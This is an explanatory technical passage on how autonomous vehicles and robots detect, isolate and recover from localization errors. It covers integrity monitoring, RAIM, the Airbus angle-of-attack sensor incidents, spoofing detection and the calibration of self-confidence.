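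A robot that knows it is lost may still be unable to work out where it is, which is a good reason for it to be able to ask a person for help. For *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026), researchers picked up a robot and put it down in ten places in each of three indoor environments, with people standing nearby. They set nav2-amcl, a widely used particle-filter program, to search the whole map after each move, so it didn't have to detect that it had been moved. It settled on a single position in seven of the ten placements in one environment, two in another and none in the third, a total of 21 failures in 30 attempts. When it succeeded, it took nearly a minute on average. The researchers' method, which estimates the robot's position from scratch at every step, succeeded every time in the two environments where nav2-amcl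 did worst, in an average of 12 to 16 seconds.

### Protection levels and alert limits

To decide what the vehicle may still do, the planner needs an estimate of how large the error could be, which a pass-or-fail check doesn't provide. A simple solution is to set a limit on the stated uncertainty. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* describes how this would have worked in an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi on 27 April 2024.

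In an incident described in a 2025 paper, a car from the Unimore team lost its inertial data for 400 milliseconds, and its estimated position left the track. The software detected the problem, stopped using the inertial data and brought the car to a safe stop. In a simulated replay, the car kept going and stayed close to its true path until the variance of its position estimate passed a limit of 0.03 m², which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 cm, and then it stopped.

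A limit on stated uncertainty is only as good as the statement, though, and integrity monitoring is an attempt to make the statement trustworthy. Engineers developed it for satellite navigation in aviation, and according to the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), standards for positioning by mobile-phone networks have since adopted it too. To the vehicle's own error bound (the protection level) and the task's limit (the alert limit), Yan and colleagues add a time-to-alert, the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and an effective warning. They define the integrity risk as the probability that, during a given operation, all of the following are true:

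- the system declares its position available for use
- the true error exceeds the alert limit
- no effective warning arrives within the time-to-alert

The risk here is that the vehicle's position estimate is badly wrong, the vehicle trusts it, and no warning comes before a set deadline. A large error with a prompt warning doesn't count towards this risk.

To calculate a protection level, the software has to consider faults that it hasn't detected. Hu and colleagues do this for satellite signals by comparing the position from all the signals with the position that would result if the software left out a suspect satellite, a pair of satellites or a whole constellation such as GPS. If the two positions differ by more than a threshold T, the software withdraws the protection level. If they differ by less, a fault may still be present, so the bound has to leave room for it. On each axis, the software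 looks for the protection level PL at which

2Q((PL − b₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((PL − Tₘ − bₘ)/σₘ) = allowed risk

Q(k) is the chance that an error following a bell curve exceeds k times its typical size in one direction. The first term covers the case without a fault, where σ₀ is the typical position error and b₀ is an allowance for small persistent biases. The sum runs over the possible faults. Each has a probability pₘ, a threshold Tₘ, and a typical error σₘ and bias allowance bₘ calculated without the suspect signals. Faults are rare, so each pₘ is small, but the bound must still include the largest discrepancy the test would let through.

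Hu and colleagues tested this on two drives in Hong Kong, with a horizontal alert limit of 15 m:

| | 22 km road route | 4.5 km among tall buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds with a valid protection level | 1,310 of 1,311 | 1,241 of 1,493 |
| Largest horizontal error while it was valid | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Valid protection levels that contained the true error | 100% | 100% |
| Time with a usable horizontal position | 87.72% | 20.83% |

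Among the tall buildings, the position was sometimes wrong by more than 50 m, but the stated error bound was larger still, so the software could detect that the car was lost. However, the car would have had no usable position for almost four fifths of the drive, even with an alert limit of 15 m, which is about 50 times looser than the 0.29 m a car needs on a local street.

Without the allowances for faults and biases, the position on the road route would have been usable for 92.98% of the drive instead of 87.72%. But during one second of that drive, the measured error was 9.996 m, while the bound without these allowances was 9.974 m. The 2 cm difference is smaller than the uncertainty of the reference position, so it doesn't prove a failure, but the simplified bound had no margin left. The full bound at that moment was 10.434 m.

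A perfect record over 2,551 seconds is also too short to show that the method meets its target risk of one in ten million per calculation. Even if every second were an independent trial, 2,551 trials without a failure would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in 850. The seconds aren't independent, because a reflected signal can distort the position estimate for a while. Hu and colleagues accordingly describe their results as consistency checks that do not validate the risk target. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on positioning in road tunnels, argues that nobody should claim integrity without measuring how often the bound contains the error, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how long warnings take.

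Warnings can take several seconds. When Hu and colleagues added errors of between −80 and +80 m to different GPS satellites, the first alert came after six seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 m. The true error stayed inside the protection level throughout, so that bound was valid even before the alert.

### Places that look alike

Perceptual aliasing occurs when two places produce the same or nearly the same sensor readings. Suppose a car is on Hill Street, but its software has matched the camera image to Mill Street, 80 m away. From that estimate, the software predicts a row of brick houses 6 m to the left, and the camera shows exactly that. The innovation is zero, so d² is zero, and the filter shrinks its stated uncertainty.

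The other checks also miss this error. In a particle filter, the particles on Mill Street fit the readings very well, so w_fast stays as high as w_slow and the software adds no random guesses. A protection level covers only the faults it was designed for, so a formula for faulty satellites doesn't account for a map search that picks the wrong street while the camera works perfectly. Further readings can't correct the mistake if they show only what the two streets have in common, because P(z | Hill Street) then equals P(z | Mill Street) and each reading leaves the odds between the streets unchanged. If the software treats each frame as new evidence for the matched street anyway, its confidence in that street will rise with every frame.

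Tests of internal consistency compare the sensor readings with those the position estimate predicts, so they miss the error when a wrong estimate predicts the right readings.

In *Breaking Déjà Vu*, Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026) used six public image collections to test ways of catching wrong matches. A place-recognition program typically condenses each image into a short numerical description and looks for the stored image with the most similar description. Many checks then judge the match by how similar the descriptions are. The paper calls this approach "fundamentally limited", because a detail that would distinguish two similar streets may already have been lost when the program condensed the images.

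The researchers tested five conventional checks on a collection of images with many repetitive city buildings. Some of these checks compare local image features rather than the condensed descriptions. With the threshold that best balanced correct matches against the number accepted, all five accepted at least 99% of the wrong matches. With a different threshold, three of them accepted so few matches that the vehicle would have had one for at most 11% of its images.

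Waheed and colleagues then gave both original images to general-purpose AI models that can process pictures and text, and asked whether the images showed the same place. Averaged over all six collections, the two best models rejected about 71% of the wrong matches. The proportion of accepted matches that were right rose from 75% to 91%, while the share of images with a correct match fell by about one percentage point. But on the repetitive city buildings, the two models still accepted 59% and 65% of the wrong matches.

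An independent check is better than one that reuses the same description, but the models were less independent than they might seem. Conventional checks had also accepted 99% of the wrong matches that the models accepted, so combining the two would remove few of the remaining errors. The two best models were also slow. The faster one took 1.85 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 26 m, and the other took almost seven seconds. Waheed and colleagues consider this too slow for checking every match in real time, and they have not yet tested the method on a robot.

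A vehicle can use its own movement to tell similar places apart with fewer resources. In *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates*, Claxton, Malone and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to reject doubtful matches and tested it on real robots. In one version, the robot takes the best verified match from its recent journey and uses wheel counts to work out its current position, so it doesn't depend on the latest image alone. A longer record is also more likely to include a difference between two similar streets. If Hill Street has a junction after 200 m and Mill Street has one after 260 m, a car on Hill Street that has matched Mill Street will see a junction 60 m earlier than expected, and the innovation test will again detect the error.

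Until the car reaches that junction, nothing it has sensed contradicts its position estimate. Because all its checks pass, it has no reason to look for a street sign or ask a person where it is, unless its map records that the two streets are easy to confuse.

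## How can a vehicle find the faulty sensor and stop relying on it?

When a check fails, the vehicle has evidence that two pieces of information conflict, but it still has to work out which one to distrust. Engineers call this step isolation. The next step, exclusion, is calculating the position without the faulty sensor. Both steps need redundancy, meaning more measurements than the minimum required to calculate a position.

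### Why two sensors aren't enough

Suppose a car has two estimates of how far it is along a road. Matching its camera images to a stored map gives 100 m, and its satellite receiver gives 118 m. Each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 m, so the two should typically differ by about 2.8 m. A difference of 18 m means at least one is almost certainly wrong, but the car can't tell which, because if it drops either estimate, nothing contradicts the other.

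The vehicle might also have a third estimate of 101 m, from matching lidar scans to the map, also with a typical error of 2 m. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) uses the same arrangement, one unknown and three equally accurate measurements, to explain how aircraft detect faulty satellite signals. In the method it describes, the software first tests all the measurements together. If that test fails, it leaves out each suspect measurement in turn and tests the rest. If one of the remaining sets passes, the software can continue with that set; otherwise, the aircraft has to break off what it was doing.

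In the road example, the plain mean of the three estimates is 106.3 m. The squared distances from this mean, divided by the variance of 4 m², add up to 51. The 99% threshold is 9.21, so the first test fails clearly. The software then tries leaving out each sensor:

| Sensor left out | Remaining estimates | Their mean | Test value (must be below 6.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 101 m and 118 m | 109.5 m | 36.1 |
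| Lidar | 100 m and 118 m | 109 m | 40.5 |
| Satellites | 100 m and 101 m | 100.5 m | 0.1 |

Only the last set passes, so the software excludes the satellites and puts the car at 100.5 m.

Joerger and Pervan also show this geometrically. They represent the disagreement among the measurements as an arrow, called the parity vector, with one dimension for each spare measurement. Three sensors and one unknown leave two spare measurements, so the arrow lies in a plane, and each sensor's fault pushes it along a different line. In the road example, the arrow points within 3° of the satellites' line and 57° away from the next nearest line. With only two sensors, the arrow has one dimension and a fault in either sensor pushes it along the same line, so its length still shows that the sensors conflict, but its direction can't show which one caused the conflict.

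Isolation is less reliable when the fault is only moderately larger than the noise. If the three estimates were 100, 106 and 112 m, the first test would fail with a value of 18. But the software could leave out either the first or the last estimate, and the remaining pair would pass with a value of 4.5. Leaving out the first would put the car at 109 m, while leaving out the last would put it at 103 m.

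Every exclusion therefore risks removing the wrong sensor. Joerger and Pervan describe this as a trade-off between integrity and continuity, which is the chance of finishing a manoeuvre without interruption. An aircraft that abandons its approach whenever it detects a fault never excludes the wrong satellite, but it abandons many approaches it could have completed safely.

### Excluding a sensor or giving it less weight

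Instead of excluding the satellites, the car could raise their assumed typical error from 2 m to 20 m. Each estimate's weight is one divided by its variance, so the satellites' weight falls to a hundredth of what it was:

position = (100/4 + 101/4 + 118/400) / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/400) ≈ 100.6 m

| Treatment of the satellite estimate | Position | Stated typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weight | 106.3 m | 1.2 m |
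| Typical error raised to 20 m | 100.6 m | 1.4 m |
| Excluded | 100.5 m | 1.4 m |

The plain mean is the least accurate of the three positions but has the smallest stated error, because the error formula includes the number of measurements but not whether they agree. The other two positions differ by only 9 cm, so in this case it hardly matters whether the vehicle excludes the faulty sensor or down-weights it.

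The choice between exclusion and down-weighting matters more when the fault is larger. If the satellites gave 1,018 m, exclusion would still put the car at 100.5 m, but down-weighting would put it at 105.1 m. Down-weighting also becomes less effective over time against a constant fault, because a filter usually assumes that errors in successive readings are unrelated. It therefore gives 100 readings with a typical error of 20 m as much combined weight as one reading with a typical error of 2 m. If fog stops the camera and lidar from working, the suspect satellite readings can gradually pull the estimated position towards 118 m.

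Down-weighting has an advantage over exclusion when a sensor has become noisier but is still right on average. A camera in light rain, for example, may still give useful but less precise positions, and the vehicle can account for this by assuming a larger typical error. Exclusion is better when a sensor is stuck or has a large constant error, because averaging can't correct either fault.

Robust weighting avoids having to choose a new typical error by hand. The software calculates a position, measures how far each estimate lies from it, reduces the weight of the distant ones, and repeats until the answer settles. One common rule, named after the statistician Peter Huber, multiplies the normal weight by

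w = 1 if |r| ≤ k, and w = k/|r| if |r| > k

where r is the distance in typical errors and k is a limit that the designer chooses. With k = 1.5, the road example settles at 102.0 m. It would settle at the same place if the satellites gave 1,018 m, because the rule caps how far one estimate can pull the answer. But the rule never removes that pull completely.

Other rules reduce an estimate's pull as it gets further away. The Cauchy rule uses w = 1/(1 + (r/c)²), and with c = 2 it puts the car at about 101.0 m. If the satellites gave 150 m, the answer would be 100.7 m, which is closer to the two good sensors. However, the answer can depend on where the calculation starts. In the 150 m case, starting from 150 m would give about 149 m and discount the camera and lidar. Robust weighting could therefore lead a car that is already confident of a wrong position to discount the sensors that contradict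 it. Starting from the median of the latest estimates, here 101 m, is safer than starting from the car's previous position.

### When to trust the sensor again

Many sensor faults are temporary. A satellite signal recovers when the car leaves a street of tall buildings, and a wet lens dries. *Intelligent location awareness for unmanned systems* (2022), a US patent, describes a drone that gives an unreliable source less weight until the source is reliable again. The patent lists several signs of trouble that the drone could check, including the noise level in the data, a mismatch with past data, and a conflict with another source, but it is hard to decide when a source has really recovered.

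The software can keep comparing an excluded sensor's readings with its predictions without letting those readings affect the position estimate. It shouldn't readmit the sensor after one good comparison. Suppose a broken sensor gives random readings, and one in ten happens to pass. If the software requires five passes in a row, the broken sensor would meet that requirement in about one of every 100,000 sets of five readings. A healthy sensor that passes 99% of the time would meet it in about 95% of sets.

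That calculation assumes that the readings are unrelated, which is false for a frozen sensor. A frozen sensor passes whenever the true value is close to the value at which it stuck, and it can keep passing until the true value changes. The sensor should therefore have to pass while the vehicle is turning, climbing or changing speed, when a working sensor's readings would change too.

The prediction also has to be precise enough that a faulty sensor would fail the test. After half a minute on inertial sensors alone, as in Song and colleagues' simulations, even a satellite signal with a 10 m error will usually pass, so passing doesn't show that the sensor works. It is better to compare the sensor with another one, or to readmit it at a low weight and raise the weight as agreement continues.

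The software can also exclude a sensor for too long, because the position estimate may be wrong instead. After a long run of rejections, it should repeat the isolation test and treat its own estimate as a possible source of the error.

### Four, five and six satellites

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) carries out these steps inside a satellite receiver. Joerger and Pervan give the minimum numbers of satellites needed when all of them belong to a single system such as GPS.

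With four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, but it can't detect a fault. Because there are as many measurements as unknowns, it can normally find a position and clock error that fit all four measurements exactly, even if one is wrong by 100 m.

A fifth satellite makes a fault detectable, because no single position will fit all five measurements if one is badly wrong. But any four of the five will fit some position perfectly, so the receiver has five candidate positions and no way to choose among them, like the car with two estimates on the road.

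With six satellites, the receiver can leave out one and still have five, which is enough for another test. The remaining measurements will agree if the satellite left out was the faulty one, and conflict if it wasn't. Six is the minimum, but the satellites also have to be well spread across the sky. If the remaining five are bunched together, the receiver may miss the fault or get only a rough position.

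A single satellite navigation system typically provides five to ten satellites at a time, according to Joerger and Pervan, whereas GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou together provide 25 to 35. Extra satellites make faults easier to isolate but also more frequent. If each satellite developed a fault once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure), a receiver using eight satellites would encounter a fault about every 12,500 hours, and one using 30 would encounter a fault about every 3,300 hours. With so many satellites, it makes little sense to interrupt a journey for each fault when the receiver could leave out the faulty satellite.

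Yang, Knight and colleagues note in *Optimal Fault Detection and Exclusion Applied in GNSS Positioning* that RAIM often allows for only one fault at a time. That assumption is reasonable for an aircraft under open sky but much weaker for a car between tall buildings, where one glass façade can reflect several signals at once. The usual practice is to exclude the most suspicious measurement, test again, and repeat until the rest agree. But two faulty measurements can distort the estimated position so much that a healthy measurement looks most suspicious and is excluded first.

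Testing every combination would avoid this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 satellites, there are 30 ways to leave out one, 435 ways to leave out two, and 4,060 ways to leave out three. *Reduced Subset Analysis for Multi-Constellation ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and Enge, 2014) reduces the work by ignoring many of the less likely combinations and covering others by leaving out whole satellite systems. If eight of the satellites are GPS, a position calculated without GPS is unaffected by any of the 28 possible pairs or 56 possible triples of faulty GPS satellites. This makes the position less precise, because the receiver gives up eight satellites when perhaps only two are faulty.

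*Implementation of the Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (2023) describes Advanced RAIM as a proposed successor to RAIM. It uses several satellite navigation systems and two radio frequencies. Hu and colleagues used a version of it in Hong Kong, and their results among tall buildings illustrate that even a good method of excluding faulty signals can't provide a usable position when too few good signals remain.

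### When the vote goes against the good sensor

In the road example, the software relied on the camera and lidar because their positions agreed. But both positions came from matching sensor data to the same stored map. Suppose roadworks have moved the junction that both use as a landmark, and the car is actually at 118 m. Both positions are then about 18 m short.

The readings are still 100, 101 and 118 m, so the calculation is the same as before. The software excludes the satellites, and the remaining test value is 0.1, low enough to suggest no fault. But the car is now 17.5 m from its estimated position, while the stated typical error is 1.4 m. Robust weighting and down-weighting fail in the same way. A fault like this, in which one cause corrupts several sensors at once, is called a common-cause fault.

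The chance that the vote is right depends on how often such faults happen. Suppose the satellites are this badly wrong on one trip in 1,000, and the map on one trip in 10,000. Both explanations fit the readings equally well, so the odds are ten to one that the satellites are wrong. That leaves a 9% chance that the excluded sensor was the good one, which the stated error of 1.4 m does not account for. If the map were wrong as often as the satellites, the vote would have only a 50% chance of being right.

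Independent faults are much less of a threat. If the camera and lidar each failed on one trip in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both would fail on only one trip in a million, and their errors would then have to match to within a few metres to win the vote.

### Two frozen sensors off Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. Two pilots were flying it, but its computers depended on redundant sensors much as an autonomous vehicle's do. The flight was meant to check the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned the leased plane to Air New Zealand.

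An A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. In a flight-control mode called normal law, the computers use the sensors to stop the pilots from reaching such an angle. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the French investigators' account of a flight on which two of these sensors failed. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water had entered two of them. The water froze during the cruise, and within about two minutes sensors 1 and 2 had stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°.

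The monitoring system did not warn the crew of this. The two sensors had frozen at almost the same time and at nearly the same angle, which was also a normal angle for cruising flight. The investigators concluded that the blockage had disabled the protection. They also concluded that sensor 3 was working when the stall warning sounded, because the warning came at close to the correct angle.

By then the crew had decided to demonstrate the protection by slowing down until it activated. Airbus's manual called for doing such checks at 14,000 ft, but the crew did this one at about 3,000 ft. They waited for the computers to intervene as the aircraft slowed to stall speed. When the stall warning sounded, the captain applied thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and the crew lost control. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning. *A320, vicinity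 Perpignan France, 2008* lists the low height, the improvised programme and the pilots' handling of the recovery among the contributing factors, so the sensors were not the only cause.

One check did find the fault. An aircraft's speed and angle of attack indicate how much lift its wings are producing, and therefore roughly how heavy it is. The computers compared this weight with the take-off weight minus the fuel burned, found a mismatch, and displayed a message telling the crew to check the aircraft's weight. The fuel calculation didn't depend on the frozen sensors, so the comparison could expose the fault even though the sensors' readings matched. But the crew didn't notice the message.

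An incident six years later shows in more detail how voting can favour frozen sensors. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing near Pamplona in Spain. According to BFU (2015), the German air-accident investigator, the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°. The computers compared each of the three sensors' readings with the mean of all three and rejected any sensor whose reading was too far from it. While sensors 1 and 2 remained available, the computers used only those two in their later calculations.

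Comparing three sensors with the mean of their readings can flag a working sensor as faulty. If two frozen sensors read 4.5° and a working one reads 1.5°, the mean is 3.5°. The frozen sensors are each 1° from the mean, and the working sensor is 2° from it. When two sensors agree and the third differs, the third is always twice as far from the mean as they are, so it is the first to cross any threshold on that distance.

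As the A321 gained speed, the angle at which its protection activated fell to 4.2°, below the frozen readings. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down, causing a descent of up to 4,000 ft per minute. About a minute after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected the data from the third sensor. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* confirms that this was the sensor that wasn't frozen. The pilots could hold the aircraft level only by pulling continuously on the sidestick.

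A failure message also pointed to the third sensor, and technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew tried this and it changed nothing, so human advisers can be wrong too. After looking at the three readings, the technicians suggested that the other two sensors might be frozen. Nearly an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off the second sensor's unit, which disabled the protection. The aircraft then flew normally again and landed safely.

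The computers on the A320 at Perpignan may have treated the third sensor differently. On both flights the frozen sensors agreed with each other, but near Perpignan the protection failed to activate when the crew needed it, while near Pamplona it activated when nothing was wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, with no vote. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* traces the start of the Ethiopian Airlines emergency to the failure of the left sensor.

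### Defences against a shared fault

Sensors that fail from the same cause can still disagree. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports that blocked drain holes corrupted all three airspeed systems on an airliner. The errors appeared at various times during the take-off and climb, and the aircraft's systems detected them and disconnected the autopilot. A shared fault is dangerous when it affects several sensors in the same way at the same time.

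One defence is to check each sensor against the reading it should give, instead of only comparing it with the other sensors. If gyroscopes show that an aircraft has raised its nose sharply and an angle-of-attack reading hasn't changed by even a tenth of a degree, that sensor is probably stuck, whatever the other two angle-of-attack sensors show. The US regulator, the FAA, has required new flight-control computers for certain A319, A320 and A321 aircraft. It says they are better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

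The software can also record which sensors depend on the same thing. If the car on the road treated its camera and lidar matches as one source, because both rely on the map, it would have one source placing it at about 100 m and another at 118 m. It couldn't tell which was right, but its stated uncertainty would cover both positions. A wheel count from the last junction could then decide between them, because it depends on neither the current map nor the satellites. If that count put the car at 117 m, give or take 3 m, the map would be the most likely cause of the disagreement.

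A vehicle that can't tell which sensors are faulty can sometimes turn off the function that depends on them. After the A321 incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three data units if the protection activated wrongly. This deactivates the protection without the crew having to identify the frozen sensors. Similarly, a car could stop using its map for lane changes, follow the visible lane markings, and look for a place to pull over.

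### Catching false satellite signals

In spoofing, someone deliberately transmits false satellite signals. A receiver that accepts them may calculate a position far from its true one. RAIM can detect spoofing if the false signals conflict with one another or with genuine ones. But if all the signals the receiver accepts fit the same false position, RAIM finds no contradiction, however many satellites it uses. This is another common-cause fault, and the remedy is to compare the satellites as a group with sensors that don't rely on them.

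The simplest check compares the satellite position with wheel counts. If a car is waiting at a traffic light and its satellite position slides 15 m down the road while its wheels don't turn, the satellite position is wrong. In a moving car, the software can estimate the current position by adding up wheel counts and inertial data from the last position it had good reason to trust. At 54 km/h, the car covers 900 m in a minute, so drift of 1% gives this estimate a typical error of 9 m. If the satellite position has a typical error of 3 m, the two positions typically differ by about 9.5 m. A false shift of 30 m is more than three times that difference, so the satellite position fails the check.

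The dead-reckoned position must not use the suspect satellites during that minute. An ordinary filter corrects its position with every fix, so a false signal that changes gradually can shift the prediction along with it. Hu and colleagues found that a single satellite range drifting by 2 m per second was much harder to catch than one that jumped. A separate calculation without satellites keeps the false signal from shifting the prediction, but its own drift limits how long it remains useful.

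Matching camera or lidar data to a map gives a position whose error doesn't grow with distance travelled. If that error is typically 0.5 m and the satellite error is still 3 m, the 99% threshold is about 8 m, and the comparison will catch any larger false shift, however slowly it built up. The map match can also be wrong, particularly on streets that look alike, so the strongest evidence that the satellite position is wrong is when the camera and wheel sensors agree with each other but not with the receiver.

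Wheel data greatly improved fault detection in simulations by Song and colleagues (2025), but the simulated faults were in individual signals. A set of false signals that agreed with one another would be a harder test.

*Intelligent location awareness for unmanned systems* adds another comparison, with positions that nearby drones send by radio. This helps if those drones have worked out their positions by other means. If they all rely on satellite receivers in the same area, the same false signals may mislead them too, so their agreement is weak evidence that a position is correct.

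Once the vehicle has decided that the satellite signals are false, it should exclude all of them, including any that look healthy on their own. It then needs map matching to continue normally, because with dead reckoning alone, at 1% drift, its position error exceeds the 0.29 m limit for a local street after 29 m. When the satellite signals appear to recover, the vehicle also needs the camera or lidar to confirm them, because its dead-reckoned position may by then be too uncertain to distinguish a genuine signal from a false one.

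## How far can a vehicle's judgement of its own competence be trusted?

Besides looking for contradictions in its readings, a vehicle can estimate how likely it is to be right or to manage the next part of its journey. Its planner can use this estimate to decide whether to continue, but only if the estimate is accurate. Engineers can check the accuracy by running the system on cases where they know the right answer.

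### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, engineers sort the system's decisions into groups with similar confidence scores and work out what share of each group was correct. These are invented results for 1,000 decisions about what a camera is seeing:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
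| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 99% | 500 | 450 | 90% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (decisions in group / all decisions) × |share correct − stated confidence|

ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.075

An average gap of 7.5 percentage points obscures the most dangerous group, the 500 decisions the system makes with 99% confidence. It should be wrong in 5 of them, but it is wrong in 50. A car that asked for help only when its confidence fell below 90% would not ask for help with any of those 50.

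To be useful, a score must have a low calibration error and also be lower when the system is wrong than when it is right. The system is right in 780 of the 1,000 cases, so if it gave every decision a score of 78%, its calibration error would be zero, but the car couldn't use the score to tell which decisions were doubtful.

### Why unfamiliar objects can get high scores

Calibration can be good on the test examples and poor on the road, because the road contains things that the test examples didn't. Part of the reason is the way a typical image classifier calculates its confidence. The network gives each category c a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

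P(c) = e^(z for c) / sum of e^z over all categories

Suppose a classifier's categories are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the camera image shows a mattress lying in the road. If the raw scores are 6, 1 and 0, the classifier reports a car with 99.1% confidence. The probabilities of the three categories have to add up to one, so none is left for "something else".

The raw scores also depend on how far an object lies from the learned boundary between categories, which is different from how closely it resembles the training examples. With only two categories, a lead of 2 in the raw score gives 88% confidence, and a lead of 8 gives 99.97%. An extreme object, such as an unusually large one, can lie far from the boundary and so receive high confidence, even if it is unlike any of the training examples.

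Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the vehicle classifies the mattress as a car with 88% confidence instead of 99.1%, which is still far too high. Engineers choose T to fit a set of labelled examples, so temperature scaling corrects the average overconfidence on examples like those and may be wrong for other kinds.

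Out-of-distribution detection tests directly whether an input resembles the training data. One method trains a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary road images, then flags any image the network rebuilds badly as unfamiliar. This can catch the mattress, but unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, and familiar ones can still cause mistakes. Kuhn's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), lists unfamiliar data as only one source of failure, alongside ambiguous or damaged input and badly trained or designed models.

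### Estimating whether the whole task will succeed

A van can recognise every object on its route and still plan its journey badly. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) propose that a machine should assess its competence at a whole task. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides self-confidence into five factors. The delivery van examples below are invented.

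| Factor | What it measures | What might lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the user's standard | Many simulated trips arrive late |
| Solver quality | How good the plan is compared with what better planning could achieve | The van had half a second to search for a route |
| Model quality | How well the van's internal model matches the world | A bridge on the map has closed |
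| Alignment quality | Whether the van's goal matches what the user wants | The van minimises time, but the parcel is fragile |
| Past experience | How the task compares with earlier ones | The van has never driven in snow |

The worked examples use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a task. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward r for each step. The planner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected value of

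U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

Most planners calculate only a policy's expected value, but two policies with the same average can have very different risks. For outcome assessment, the software simulates the policy many times and compares the whole spread of results with a standard that a person has set. If 930 of 1,000 simulated trips take less than 20 minutes, the van's confidence in a 20-minute delivery can be fairly high. If the customer wants the parcel in 15 minutes and only 400 trips are that fast, its confidence should fall, even though neither the van nor its plan has changed. The framework also accounts for how far the results exceed or miss the standard.

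Solver quality is harder to calculate because finding the best possible plan may take more computing time than the van has. Israelsen and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, a model that quickly predicts performance without the full calculation.

The paper demonstrates outcome assessment and solver quality by simulating an imaginary delivery vehicle in hostile surroundings under a range of conditions. It does not work out the other three factors in detail, and leaves them, along with validation on real systems, as open problems. This matters a great deal for a lost vehicle, because one of the three, model quality, is the factor that should reveal that the vehicle is wrong about its position. If a van's software places it on Hill Street when it is on Mill Street, all 1,000 simulated trips start from Hill Street and may succeed, so outcome assessment would report high confidence in a plan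 that can't work.

### Learning from past takeovers

Kuhn's approach needs no model of why a vehicle fails. He worked with BMW on predicting disengagements, in which an automated driving system stops driving and a person has to take over. He trained classifiers on recordings of past disengagements and uneventful driving so they would learn what tends to come before a failure.

The recordings were ten-second sequences with three kinds of data. One classifier used the car's speed, steering angle, rotation and acceleration, and was right 78.8% of the time. Another used the car's planned paths and reached 79.6%. Planned paths can be informative because a planner in difficulty may keep revising them. A third classifier used camera images and reached 85.1%, and a combination of all three reached 89.1%. The combination predicted more than 86% of the failures seven seconds ahead and raised a false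 alarm in less than 15% of the uneventful sequences. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 m in seven seconds, which is enough distance to slow down or stop.

Kuhn also trained a separate monitor to predict how well each sensor would perform, then weighted each sensor based on its predicted chance of success. This improved an existing object-detection network by 4.6%. Unlike the voting methods used to isolate faulty satellites, this kind of monitor can lower a camera's weight because the image looks bad, before the camera's data conflicts with any other data.

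However, a predictor that learns from takeovers learns least about cases where the car is lost but confident. If the car made a mistake that neither the software nor the test driver noticed, there was no takeover, and the recording would count as a success. The predictor may also miss failures unlike any in its training data, so unfamiliar inputs remain a problem.

Newer checks can draw on far more general knowledge than Kuhn's classifiers. But when Waheed and colleagues tested AI models in 2026, even the best ones accepted most of the wrong matches among repetitive city buildings.

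### Why most alarms can be false even with a good detector

Suppose a vehicle gets into trouble in 1 of every 1,000 decisions. A detector catches 95% of the trouble and raises a false alarm in 2% of the decisions where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 decisions, it produces on average 0.95 real alarms and about 20 false ones (0.02 × 999). About 1 in 21 alarms is therefore real.

In general, if p is the share of decisions with trouble, d the share of trouble that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then

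P(trouble | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If one decision in 1,000 involves trouble, and the detector catches 95% of trouble with a 2% false-alarm rate, only 4.5% of its alarms are real. Catching all the trouble would raise that share only to 4.8%, because nearly all the alarms come from the 999 decisions without trouble. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Kuhn reports limits of 86% detection and 15% false alarms for predictions seven seconds ahead. At those rates, the same 1,000 decisions would produce about 151 alarms, of which about one would be real.

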